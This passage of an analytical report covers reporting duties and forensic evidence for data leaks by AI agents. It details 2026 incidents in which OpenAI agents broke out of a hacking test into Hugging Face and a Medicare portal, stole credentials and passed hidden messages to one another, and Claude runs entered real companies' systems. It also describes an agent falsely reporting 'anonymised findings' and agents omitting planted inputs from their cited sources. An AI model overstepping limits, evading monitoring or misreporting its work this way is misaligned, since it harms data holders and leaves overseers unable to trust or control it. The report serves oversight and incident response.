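Australia's plans come closest to filling the gap. The government wants frontier developers to report incidents involving their systems and a new regulator to enforce this, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The review behind the plans recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reports with deadlines, including for "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to its third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting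 After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). News reports such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) nonetheless treat the duty as settled. The government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the review's findings.

That wording would cover the Medicare break-in whether or not the agent reached personal data. It might also cover the model that got past OpenAI's controls and posted a contest result on GitHub. The planned duties are for frontier developers, so they probably wouldn't cover an ordinary company whose agent emails records to a stranger.

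The American plans are voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a set of commitments AI companies made with President Trump. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. An auditor might come across an unreported leak, but none of these steps obliges anyone to report one.

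The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, among other things. The compact has no agreed text yet, so nobody can tell whether it would cover a particular data leak.

### The aviation model

Aviation has collected reports of near misses for half a century. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

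The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details before publishing the lessons. In return, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and airlines have to report accidents separately.

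Some of the conditions that make this work also hold for AI agents. Many organisations run the same few models, as many airlines fly the same aircraft, so one company's near miss can be a useful warning to the rest. The people who see the problem first are often engineers who want to fix it.

Anonymity is much harder to provide. The experts who drafted the EU's code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its rules for advanced models. With so few companies, a description of the model's behaviour may identify the developer even after an analyst removes the company's name.

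The AI laws also don't separate the body that collects reports from the one that enforces the rules as clearly as the FAA and NASA do. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue developers for violations. Companies that sign the EU code accept that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but that is weaker than a promise not to penalise them.

The biggest difference from aviation is that pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed, whereas an AI agent may leak data without anyone watching. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only by searching its stored runs. A confidential reporting scheme for AI agents would therefore need a duty to search traces as well as a safe place to report what they show. It could still be useful on a smaller scale, for engineers who notice something odd and currently have nobody outside the company to tell.

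### Objections to another report

Companies already complain about having to report the same incident several times, and the AI Act only partly avoids this. The provider of a system used for hiring, credit scoring or another purpose in Annex III has to report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73 if another EU law imposes an equivalent reporting duty. A leak of personal data would count as such an infringement, so the provider would still have to report it twice where breach law already applies. California and New York can accept reports made under a federal standard in place of their own, if they find one strict enough. A shared form, with extra questions about the model for incidents involving an agent, would remove much of the duplication. Duplication is less of a concern in cases like the Medicare break-in, where the operator may have had no other report to file.

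Early reports may also identify the wrong model or omit half the data. As under the GDPR, a company can complete its report later, and the EU code doesn't require the root cause in the first one. Too many reports could be a bigger problem. The Commission read the fundamental-rights clause narrowly to keep out reports that need no action from the authorities. A duty to report every failed attempt within 72 hours would overwhelm a small office, so it would make more sense to require prompt notice of successful break-ins and a periodic summary of failed ones.

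A report can also give attackers instructions. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a way to run commands on a server that the agency had not yet repaired, and publishing it that day would have been reckless. Both American laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests for reasons like this, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the public may then never see the reports. California will publish only an anonymous summary each year, starting in 2027, and New York will follow in 2028. A better compromise would be to tell the data holder at once and publish the details after the repair, which is how security researchers usually handle software flaws.

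Lawmakers have taken the burden on small operators more seriously than any other objection. SB 53 was written to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the EU code allows simpler compliance for small model providers. As a result, these laws place no duty on most of the organisations that run agents. If a plumbing firm's AI assistant emails out its customer list, the firm doesn't have to report the leak under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. That seems right if the only alternative is to require a root-cause analysis that the firm has no means of doing.

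An easier way to include such firms would be to have them send the model's developer a short description of what happened. The developer has the staff and the model, so it could look for a pattern and report it. Companies that sign the EU code already promise to tell users and other third parties how to report serious incidents to them. If sending a description were compulsory, it would take a small firm perhaps an hour, provided it had noticed the leak and could describe it without disclosing the customer list again.

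## What the records can and cannot prove

An organisation that reports a leak has to say what data got out, and it should stay silent only if it is confident that none did. It needs records for both. A good log can often prove that a particular piece of data went out in a particular tool call. Proving that no data got out is much harder with any log, and investigators who report "no evidence of exfiltration" may have had little chance of finding any.

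### One run, step by step

Suppose a gym chain asks its agent to find out why members cancelled in May and to post the findings, without personal details, on an outside marketing agency's project board. The chain logs the arguments and result of every tool call.

One of the members who cancelled is a retired head teacher with a YO21 postcode. Her reason in the customer table reads "PD dx in March, hands too shaky for weights". The agent posts a summary that includes the sentence "One former school leader near Whitby gave up lifting after a Parkinson's diagnosis."

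| Step in the log | What the log establishes | What it only suggests | Record elsewhere that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The manager asks for findings without personal details | The wording of the request, and the account it came from | That the manager typed it | Sign-in records for the account |
| 2. The agent queries the customer table and gets 1,800 rows | Which rows came back | That all of them reached the model, since the software may shorten a long result | The model provider's copy of the input |
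| 3. The agent opens the agency's brief, which asks for "real member stories" | The text of the page at that moment | That the brief is why the agent included the head teacher | None; the agency's copy confirms only the text |
| 4. The model writes the summary | The wording | Which row the sentence about Whitby came from | The customer table, if nobody has changed it since |
| 5. The agent posts the summary, and the call times out | That the agent tried to send this text | That the attempt failed | The board's record of uploads |
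| 6. The agent posts it again and gets back a link | That the board accepted the text | That only the agency could see it | The board's sharing settings and viewing history |
| 7. The agent tells the manager that it shared "anonymised findings" | That the agent wrote this | That the findings were anonymous | The post itself |

The post and the customer table together show that a member's diagnosis almost certainly went to the agency's board. This is enough evidence for the gym to start preparing a breach notice.

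The timeout in step 5 means only that no reply arrived in time. The board may still have stored the text. If it did, there are two copies, and deleting the one behind the link would leave the other online. Even a complete log on the gym's side can't show whether this happened, so the gym has to ask the agency.

The gym can get this far only because its log includes arguments and results. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records each database call but omits the query and the data returned. With a log like that, the gym couldn't determine whether the run broke a rule against sending health information outside. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third possible audit result, alongside compliance and violation. They prove that one missing field can make an audit undecidable, however many events the log contains.

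If the records have a gap, as Copilot's incomplete logs did, nobody can fill it later. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that even a more detailed trace may lack the evidence needed to answer a particular question.

A step missing from the log is also ambiguous. If the log has no entry for the manager's approval, either nobody approved the post or the software doesn't record approvals. Nian and colleagues suggest logging the start and end of every phase of a run so that an investigator can tell these two cases apart, but they consider the problem unsolved.

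Real agent software has some of these gaps. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. They copied the disk after each action and checked which files had changed. OpenClaw's transcripts match each tool call to its result, so an investigator could recover the query and both posts. But OpenClaw doesn't store the exact text the model received, so the doubt about step 2 would remain.

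OpenClaw also deletes its separate runtime logs after 24 hours, so an investigator who arrives two days later probably can't compare them with the transcript. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript.

### Reworded data and data labels

To check whether any members' data left, the gym would probably search the agent's outgoing calls for names, email addresses and phone numbers. The search would find nothing, because the sentence about the head teacher has no phrase in common with her row in the table, even though people in a small town could easily work out who she is.

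How often exact matching misses a leak depends on the kind of data. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) reports on 200 labelled outputs from agent systems, of which 100 leaked sensitive content. Exact matching missed 12 of the 100 leaks. That is a fairly good result for such a simple method, but it would be a mistake to expect the same for medical notes.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested a detector that combined fixed patterns with software for recognising names and similar items. The test used 3,262 pieces of text known to contain a protected value. The detector caught 85% of names, addresses and similar values, 65% of values with a set format (such as account numbers), and only 36% of values that are sensitive because of their meaning (such as diagnoses and legal strategies).

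The detector also caught only 39% of formatted values in the arguments of tool calls, which is where data leaves, compared with 85% in messages between agents. Some of these misses are easy to fix. Adding a rule for local phone numbers raised their detection rate from 20% to 99%, but no such rule exists for a diagnosis. A language model did much better in a small test, catching 39 of 40 protected values and raising no false alarms on 20 harmless texts.

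The benchmark *AgentLeak* (2026) combines searches for planted markers and known formats with a language model that judges whether a text discloses the same information in other words.

If the software carries data labels from step to step, a search for leaked data doesn't have to depend on the model's wording. In the gym's run, the summary would inherit the label "member data" from the query result in step 2, so a search for outgoing calls with that label would find both attempts to post the summary. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes FIDES, a system that attaches labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces them while the agent runs.

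The problem is that everything downstream inherits the label, even a post that said only "31% of members left because of the price". *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with 400 test scenarios. In half of them, information from a source, such as a web page or a stored document, actually reached or influenced a sensitive action, such as writing a report or sending an email, while in the other half it did not.

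Exact or partly matching text was the main evidence for only 60 of the 200 real flows. In 85, the agent had reworded the content, and in 15, a match appeared only after a long source was split into pieces. In the other 40, the source changed what the agent decided to do, but none of the source's content appeared in the action.

In Cai and colleagues' test, FIDES, which treats a path from source to action as strong evidence of a flow, raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 real flows. The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, which was built to stop risky calls as they happen. Cai and colleagues' tool, NeuroTaint, raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 flows. It follows the labels and then compares meanings, and it stores labels alongside anything the agent saves to memory so that they survive until a later session. Because the same people built the tool and the test, NeuroTaint may do less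 well on a real company's logs. Still, the comparison suggests that a sensible procedure is to use labels to reduce thousands of outgoing calls to a short list, which a person or a model then reads.

A match in meaning doesn't prove a leak either, because models make things up. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, only 48% of the names, phone numbers and similar values that the researchers could check were correct. An investigator who finds a phone number in an outgoing post should look it up in the customer table before telling a member that it leaked.

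### The agent's explanation of its own actions

At the end of the run, the agent told the manager that it had shared "anonymised findings". It had left out the names, but the post still identified the head teacher. The log proves that the agent made this claim, but not that the claim was true. The gym can check that by reading the post.

The reasoning that some models write before they act is also limited as evidence. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning the model's provider sends back, and that for some leading models this is a summary, with the original withheld or encrypted. An investigator therefore sees only what the provider chose to release. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recommends treating agents' accounts of themselves as leads. This seems right, especially as some of the transcripts from that incident contained falsifications.

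There is also a little direct evidence that agents leave out the source that matters. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran agents in a simulated bank and made them list, before each action, the inputs they were relying on. In four runs, an agent took an unauthorised action after reading text planted by an attacker. In all four, its list for that action omitted the input containing the planted text, although in two of them it had cited that input earlier. An investigator relying only on the list for that action would have missed the planted text, but four runs of one model on one task can't show how common such omissions are.

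The gym could instead test the cause directly by deleting the request for "real member stories" from the agency's brief, running the agent again and seeing whether the head teacher still appears. Yun and colleagues tried something similar on one case, but the result was inconclusive because the unauthorised action didn't recur in two runs with the suspect text or in two runs without it. Models can act differently on identical inputs, so even a complete record of the input doesn't give a unique explanation of the output, as Gruber and Hilgert point out.

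Repeating the run many times could still show that the brief makes such disclosures more likely, which would be enough reason to change it. The gym doesn't have to wait for those results before telling the head teacher, since the log already shows what the agent sent.

### Language models as investigators

Few operators have the staff to read their agents' logs, so many will use a language model to do it. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how reliable the results are.

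*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents 51 test cases built from Windows and Linux logs, which record low-level events such as a program opening a file or connecting to another machine. In seven of the cases, a simulated attacker took data out. The researchers split the logs into 400-line pieces and asked five models which files had left the computer and when. They asked the same about 15 cases of harmless activity to see how often the models raised false alarms. The table sums the results for the benchmark's two collections of logs, about 76,000 lines in all.

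| Model | Thefts found, out of 7 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 5 |

GPT-5's result would be useful in practice, since a person can check ten alerts in a morning. The models did better at finding stolen data than at the benchmark's other tasks, such as spotting an attacker who moves from one computer to another.

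However, the results depended on how many lines the model read at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five thefts in one of the collections when it read 400 lines at a time, but only two when it read 200, 800 or 1,600. Anand and colleagues describe performance as fairly stable across piece sizes, which is true of some tasks but not this one. With so few thefts, some of the difference may be chance. Still, an investigator working on a real leak has no list of known thefts to check the results against, and so can't tell which size is working.

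The models also relied heavily on names. Across all the benchmark's tasks, at least four of the five models raised the same false alarm in 19 cases, and in 18 of these they cited suspicious-sounding names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". A model that looks for such names could miss a leak by an agent that uses an approved tool to post a summary to a familiar website, because nothing in the tool's name is suspicious.

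All five models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the test was easier than most real searches in one respect. It assumed that an alert had already pointed the investigator to the right part of the log, and the log for each theft covered at most 36 minutes of activity. The benchmark doesn't measure how well a model can find one bad post among months of ordinary ones.

Yun and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish what a record proves from what it makes likely. They took 64 saved actions from their simulated bank. In one, an agent read a bill and sent money to the account number on it, citing an input labelled "in-3". A separate table showed that "in-3" was the bill. The researchers removed the table and asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which record the agent had cited. The bill is a good guess, but nobody can confirm it without the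 table.

In 28 of the 64 cases, the only justified answer without the table was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet still gave an unsupported answer in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers happened to match the full record, so a test that scored only accuracy would have given it high marks for guessing. Luna gave an unsupported answer in 21 of the 28 cases, and 12 of those answers matched.

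Guessing matters in a leak investigation because the four wrong answers will appear in the report with the same confidence as the 22 right ones. Asking a second model isn't much protection, because in 11 cases both models gave the same correct answer without the evidence to support it.

Putting the table back helped a lot. Sonnet then gave a properly supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. But a simple program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table, including when that answer was "can't tell". Ordinary software is therefore better suited to questions such as which records contain an account number. Models are more useful for questions of meaning, such as connecting "former school leader near Whitby" with a retired head teacher in YO21, which text matching would miss.

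The study is limited because it used a simulated bank and only one answer from each model under each condition. The researchers also removed the table on purpose, so the results don't show how often real logs lack one.

### What "no evidence of exfiltration" means

"No evidence of a leak" can describe a thorough search that found nothing, or a quick look at a log that could never have contained any sign of the leak. For example, the email tool postmark-mcp secretly copied every message to its developer, but the trace of an agent using it would never have shown the copying.

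The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021) include an invented case in which the Board accepts logs as evidence that no data left a company's network. Ransomware locks a small manufacturer's files, but the company logs all data leaving its network, including email, and the logs show no outgoing traffic during the attack. The Board agrees that the company needn't notify the regulator, partly because the company had encrypted the files before the attack and had a backup.

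The Board's warning about edited logs comes from the next example and applies only if the company didn't send copies of the logs to a central server. An organisation that is unsure of the details of the access should assume the worse possibility when assessing the risk.

How much a clean search should reassure anyone depends on two numbers. Let p be the chance of a leak before the search. Let d be the chance that a leak, if there was one, would leave a trace that the search finds. Suppose p is 0.2 and d is 0.6, and imagine 1,000 runs like this. Data leaks in 200 of them, and the search detects 120 of these leaks and misses 80. It also finds nothing in the 800 runs without a leak. So 880 searches come back clean, and in 80 of those runs, or about 9%, data leaked anyway. In general, the chance of a leak after a clean search is:

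p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If d is zero, a clean search leaves the chance of a leak unchanged at 20%. If d is 0.9, the chance falls to about 2%. The starting estimate, p, matters just as much. If a stranger has already turned up with a member's details, p might be 0.8, and a clean search with the same d of 0.6 would still leave a 62% chance of a leak.

The value of d is easy to overestimate because it depends on three conditions. The log must cover the route the data took, the entry must still exist, and the search must recognise the data. If the probabilities are 90%, 90% and 75%, then d is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.6. For diagnoses and other data that has to be recognised by its meaning, a pattern search might catch only 36%, as in the test described above. Then d falls to 0.29, and the chance of a leak after a clean search rises from 9% to 15%.

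Repeating the same search of the same log adds no evidence, but searching a separate record can help a great deal. Suppose the gym also checks its egress records, and that these would reveal 60% of leaks whether or not the agent's log did. If both searches are clean, the chance of a leak falls from 9% to 4%. Combining an operator's log with outside evidence therefore helps, but only if the two miss different leaks. Both searches could easily miss a short text sent to a service that the company uses all day.

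A reader can't estimate d from the words "no evidence of exfiltration" alone. For the phrase to mean anything, the report has to state:

- which logs the investigators searched, and whether these include the full text that agents sent
- the period that the logs cover, and any part of it for which they no longer exist
- which agents, accounts and routes out the logs cover, and which they leave out
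- how the investigators searched, and how well the same search did on test leaks

After the July break-in, Hugging Face reported that it had found no bulk extraction from its databases on the machines it had examined. Dubach calls this finding "bounded" and warns against reading it as proof that no data left the company's systems.

The test leaks are worth the trouble because they let the gym estimate d. If the gym plants 20 fake leaks and its search finds 12, d is about 0.6. But with only 20 tests, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.81. If p is 0.2, the chance of a leak after a clean search is then between 5% and 14%. Even this range assumes that real leaks resemble the planted ones.

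For the rest of its agents' work in May, the gym might write something like this:

> We searched every tool call that our three office agents made from 1 to 31 May, including the text they sent. Two people read all 140 posts to outside services. Apart from the post about one member's diagnosis, we found no member's data. The same search found 17 of 20 test leaks. We have no logs for agents that staff run on their own laptops.

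A regulator who reads that statement knows to ask about the laptops.

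## Who noticed the known incidents, and how long it took

Three break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are documented well enough to show who noticed them, from what evidence and how quickly. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. In each case, an AI company was training or testing its own models. Hugging Face noticed the intruder on its own within days. The Australian agency didn't notice, and neither did the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact.

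### Hugging Face's own monitoring

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and thought Hugging Face might hold the answers. On Saturday 11 July, they first read files on the servers that run Hugging Face's live service.

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate important security signals from daily noise, and a combination of signals pointed to a break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company published the disclosure on Thursday 16 July and wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so it probably noticed two to five days after the agents got in.

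That was quick compared with the other incidents, but the agents moved faster, going from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that a weekend warning went unread or something similar happened, though the company doesn't say so.

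An alert shows that someone is inside but not what they have done, so Hugging Face also needed a record of the agents' actions. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which the company published on 27 July, reconstructs 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July and sorts them into about 6,280 clusters.

The data holder's server logs were only one source, and perhaps not the main one. According to a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the investigators worked from the agent's own logs on a "code sandbox", a rented space for running programs. Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack labels it a third-party sandbox, which fits OpenAI's account that an agent took over an application on the cloud service Modal and attacked from there. So some of the best evidence was on a machine that belonged to neither company, and Hugging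 Face was lucky to get it. The total covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading language models hosted by other companies. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

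OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that lets approved defenders use its models for security work. But a company under attack can't count on getting approval in the first few hours. Hugging Face advises choosing and testing a downloadable model before an incident.

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it was still checking whether customers' data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read rows from private datasets.

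The agents were looking for test answers, and most of the customer content that OpenAI describes is test material. It includes a 731-megabyte file from one user's account and a 16-megabyte archive, both belonging to a hacking test called CyberGym, and ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models. The agents copied some private data into public datasets on Hugging Face, where other people could access it. They encrypted the 16-megabyte archive before uploading it.

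### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

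On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity around Artifactory, a service that supplied its agents with software packages. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym but still had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. The next day, the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them.

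Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. During its investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible, and made this public on 21 July.

Neither company had identified the attacker on its own. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but wrote on 16 July that it didn't know which model was involved. OpenAI held the agents' traces, but the alert that started its investigation was about its own network. The companies linked the break-in to the agents by comparing credentials, which they could do only because each had kept its evidence and was willing to talk to the other.

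Outsiders found more evidence two months later. Forman, Kharlov and Tom, who work at a start-up called Parse, learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking into this, they found a chain of shortened web links, each containing a piece of code and the address of the next link. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes the more than 80,000 such messages that they and several colleagues decoded.

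The messages included Hugging Face keys and other sensitive data. Hugging Face had cancelled the keys in July and already had copies of the messages, but it didn't know about this list of links until the researchers reported it on 21 September, when the links had been public for over two months. Two companies and a team of outside investigators had already examined the incident, so even a well-studied leak can leave copies that nobody has told the data holder about.

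### The signs OpenAI had before the break-in

OpenAI's staff had seen the agents misbehave on at least three occasions before 11 July, according to its technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. The agents had made the board by writing notes to one another in Artifactory.
- On 27 June, an alert led responders to agents that were scanning the research network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
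- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made Artifactory crash, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Other staff had seen it in both May and June. More detailed logs would not have solved this problem, because people had already noticed the important facts, but the facts didn't reach those who could stop the tests.

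OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also notes. It also believes the safeguards on its released products would have detected the attack. It had switched these safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability, so the agents most likely to attack someone ran with less supervision than ordinary customers' agents.

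### Three months at the Medicare portal

The Medicare break-in was much smaller, and no one in Australia noticed it. An agent researching medical spending got into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI discovered the break-in in August while reviewing old traces after the Hugging Face attack.

Services Australia may have had little chance of noticing the agent. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) explains that anonymous visitors can download health statistics from the portal. The agent got in through the same public interface, so its requests could easily have been mistaken for a researcher's.

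OpenAI's warning arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, in an inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day. Information Age reports that staff found it at 2.12pm on 11 September, almost 36 hours later. They began testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

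The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September.

The usual figure for the delay before OpenAI's email is 84 days, counted from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The delay was 83 days if both dates are American or both are Australian.

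The two sides agree that there is no evidence the agent reached patients' records, but their public accounts of what else it did differed. OpenAI mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Novaknown noted at the time that this did not support Albanese's statement that the agent had written files to a server.

OpenAI mentioned the small test file in an email that came out later, which resolves part of the disagreement. The agent did write to the server, and OpenAI had reported this privately before Albanese announced it. It is still unclear whether the agent wrote anything else.

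The number of affected sites is also easy to misread. Bot Mutiny writes that the model "reached" all four government websites that Albanese mentioned, although it broke into only one. Both can be true because an agent reaches a website whenever it loads a page.

Much of the detailed timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, gave them to parliament on 23 November after Senator Fatima Payman requested them. They show delays on both sides, and that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

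### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests, though Anthropic had received no alert or complaint. Two days later, it began searching for any run in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search.

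Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look. They involved six of 141,006 runs. The tests ran in environments supplied by Irregular, a security company, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left an internet connection open. Claude had been told it had no internet access, so it generally treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

The most serious incident involved four of the six runs. Claude took credentials from a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One of them was a security company's malware scanner. Claude obtained credentials from it and then reached more of the company's systems. In the third, a test model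 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

In all four runs of the first incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had recognised a real system. Anyone reading this at the time would have had good reason to stop the test. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner.

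Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had detected anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. Anthropic doesn't say which two it reached. If one was the security company, which scans software for malware, then that company hadn't noticed malware stealing its credentials.

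An outsider can also stop an attack without learning whose it was. PyPI, the public registry where Claude had published the package, removed it automatically. This limited the damage, but Anthropic discovered the incident only months later, when it read its traces.

The search was encouragingly fast, but other operators would struggle to match its speed. Anthropic was looking for internet use in tests that should have had none, so any successful connection was suspicious. An office agent that sends email and opens websites all day would produce thousands of innocent connections. Its operator would have to check what each message contained and judge whether the recipient should have received it.

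### The delays compared

The table uses Australian dates for Medicare. Anthropic dates its earliest incidents only to April, so its row gives a range for those incidents. Later incidents may have had shorter delays.

| Case | First access | Found | By whom | Data holder told | Days from access to discovery | Days from access to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 13–16 July | Hugging Face's monitoring | 20 July, by OpenAI | 2–5 | 9 |
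| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI's review of old traces | 10 September | Up to 54 | 83 |
| Anthropic's earliest incidents | April | 24 July | Anthropic's review of old traces | 27 July; one organisation still not reached on 30 July | 85–114 | 88–117 |

In both incidents that an operator found through old traces, discovery took longer than notification. Anthropic didn't notice its incident for almost three months or more, then took three days to send its warnings. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in and at least 29 more to report it. A requirement to report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut OpenAI's total from 83 days to about 57, but would not have shortened Anthropic's delay.

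To shorten the rest of the delay, operators would have to search their traces sooner. If a company searches once every 30 days, and incidents are equally likely on any day, a break-in goes unnoticed for 15 days on average. Three more days to send a warning would bring the average delay to 18 days and the longest to 33. This estimate assumes that every search finds the break-in and leaves out the cost of reading the traces, but it suggests that routine searches would help more than a stricter deadline.

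One discovery also led to others. Anthropic searched its tests because OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review after the same attack. Without that attack, both companies might have left the relevant traces unread for much longer. Announcing an incident can therefore help organisations that were not involved in it, which is a reason to make some reports public.

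These cases give some support to both views on detection. The Hugging Face case favours evidence from outside the operator, because Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack about a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. In the other two cases, only the operator's traces led anyone to the break-in. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which both held records of what their agents had done, searched them for this kind of incident only after an attack elsewhere had become news.

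### Early notice or a complete account

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it waited four weeks to tell Services Australia because it wanted to finish its investigation before sending the affected agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

First reports of an incident are often wrong. When OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, it described the more capable of the models involved as "pre-release". A week later it said that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. The scale of the attack became clear only in late August. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the figure of roughly 700, from the review by Wijk and colleagues, with an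 earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible.

An operator might also worry about wasting a data holder's time. OpenAI was searching billions of runs, and many apparent break-ins found that way may turn out to be failed attempts or visits to public pages. A government agency that receives many vague warnings may take later ones less seriously. A hasty message about a health website could frighten patients if it becomes public before anyone has checked whether their records are safe.

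The errors in OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face did little harm to the people who had to respond. Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents had taken and which outside account they had used, and OpenAI could provide both on the first day. Cancelling a stolen key involved the same work whether two agents had used it or 700.

The four-week wait is also harder to defend because the Medicare email was only five paragraphs long. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to check that the model had not reached patients' records, but it could have reported the flaw first and said it was still checking.

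Albanese complained about the whole period from the break-in to the email. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the incident for up to 54 of those days, so the criticism that it withheld information applies only to the last 29. The earlier delay was a failure to look, which is arguably more serious but needs a different remedy.

One strong practical reason for a data holder to want early notice, even if the operator is still investigating, is that the weakness remains open and only the data holder can repair it. The agency was already working on repairs by 14 September, a few days after the email.

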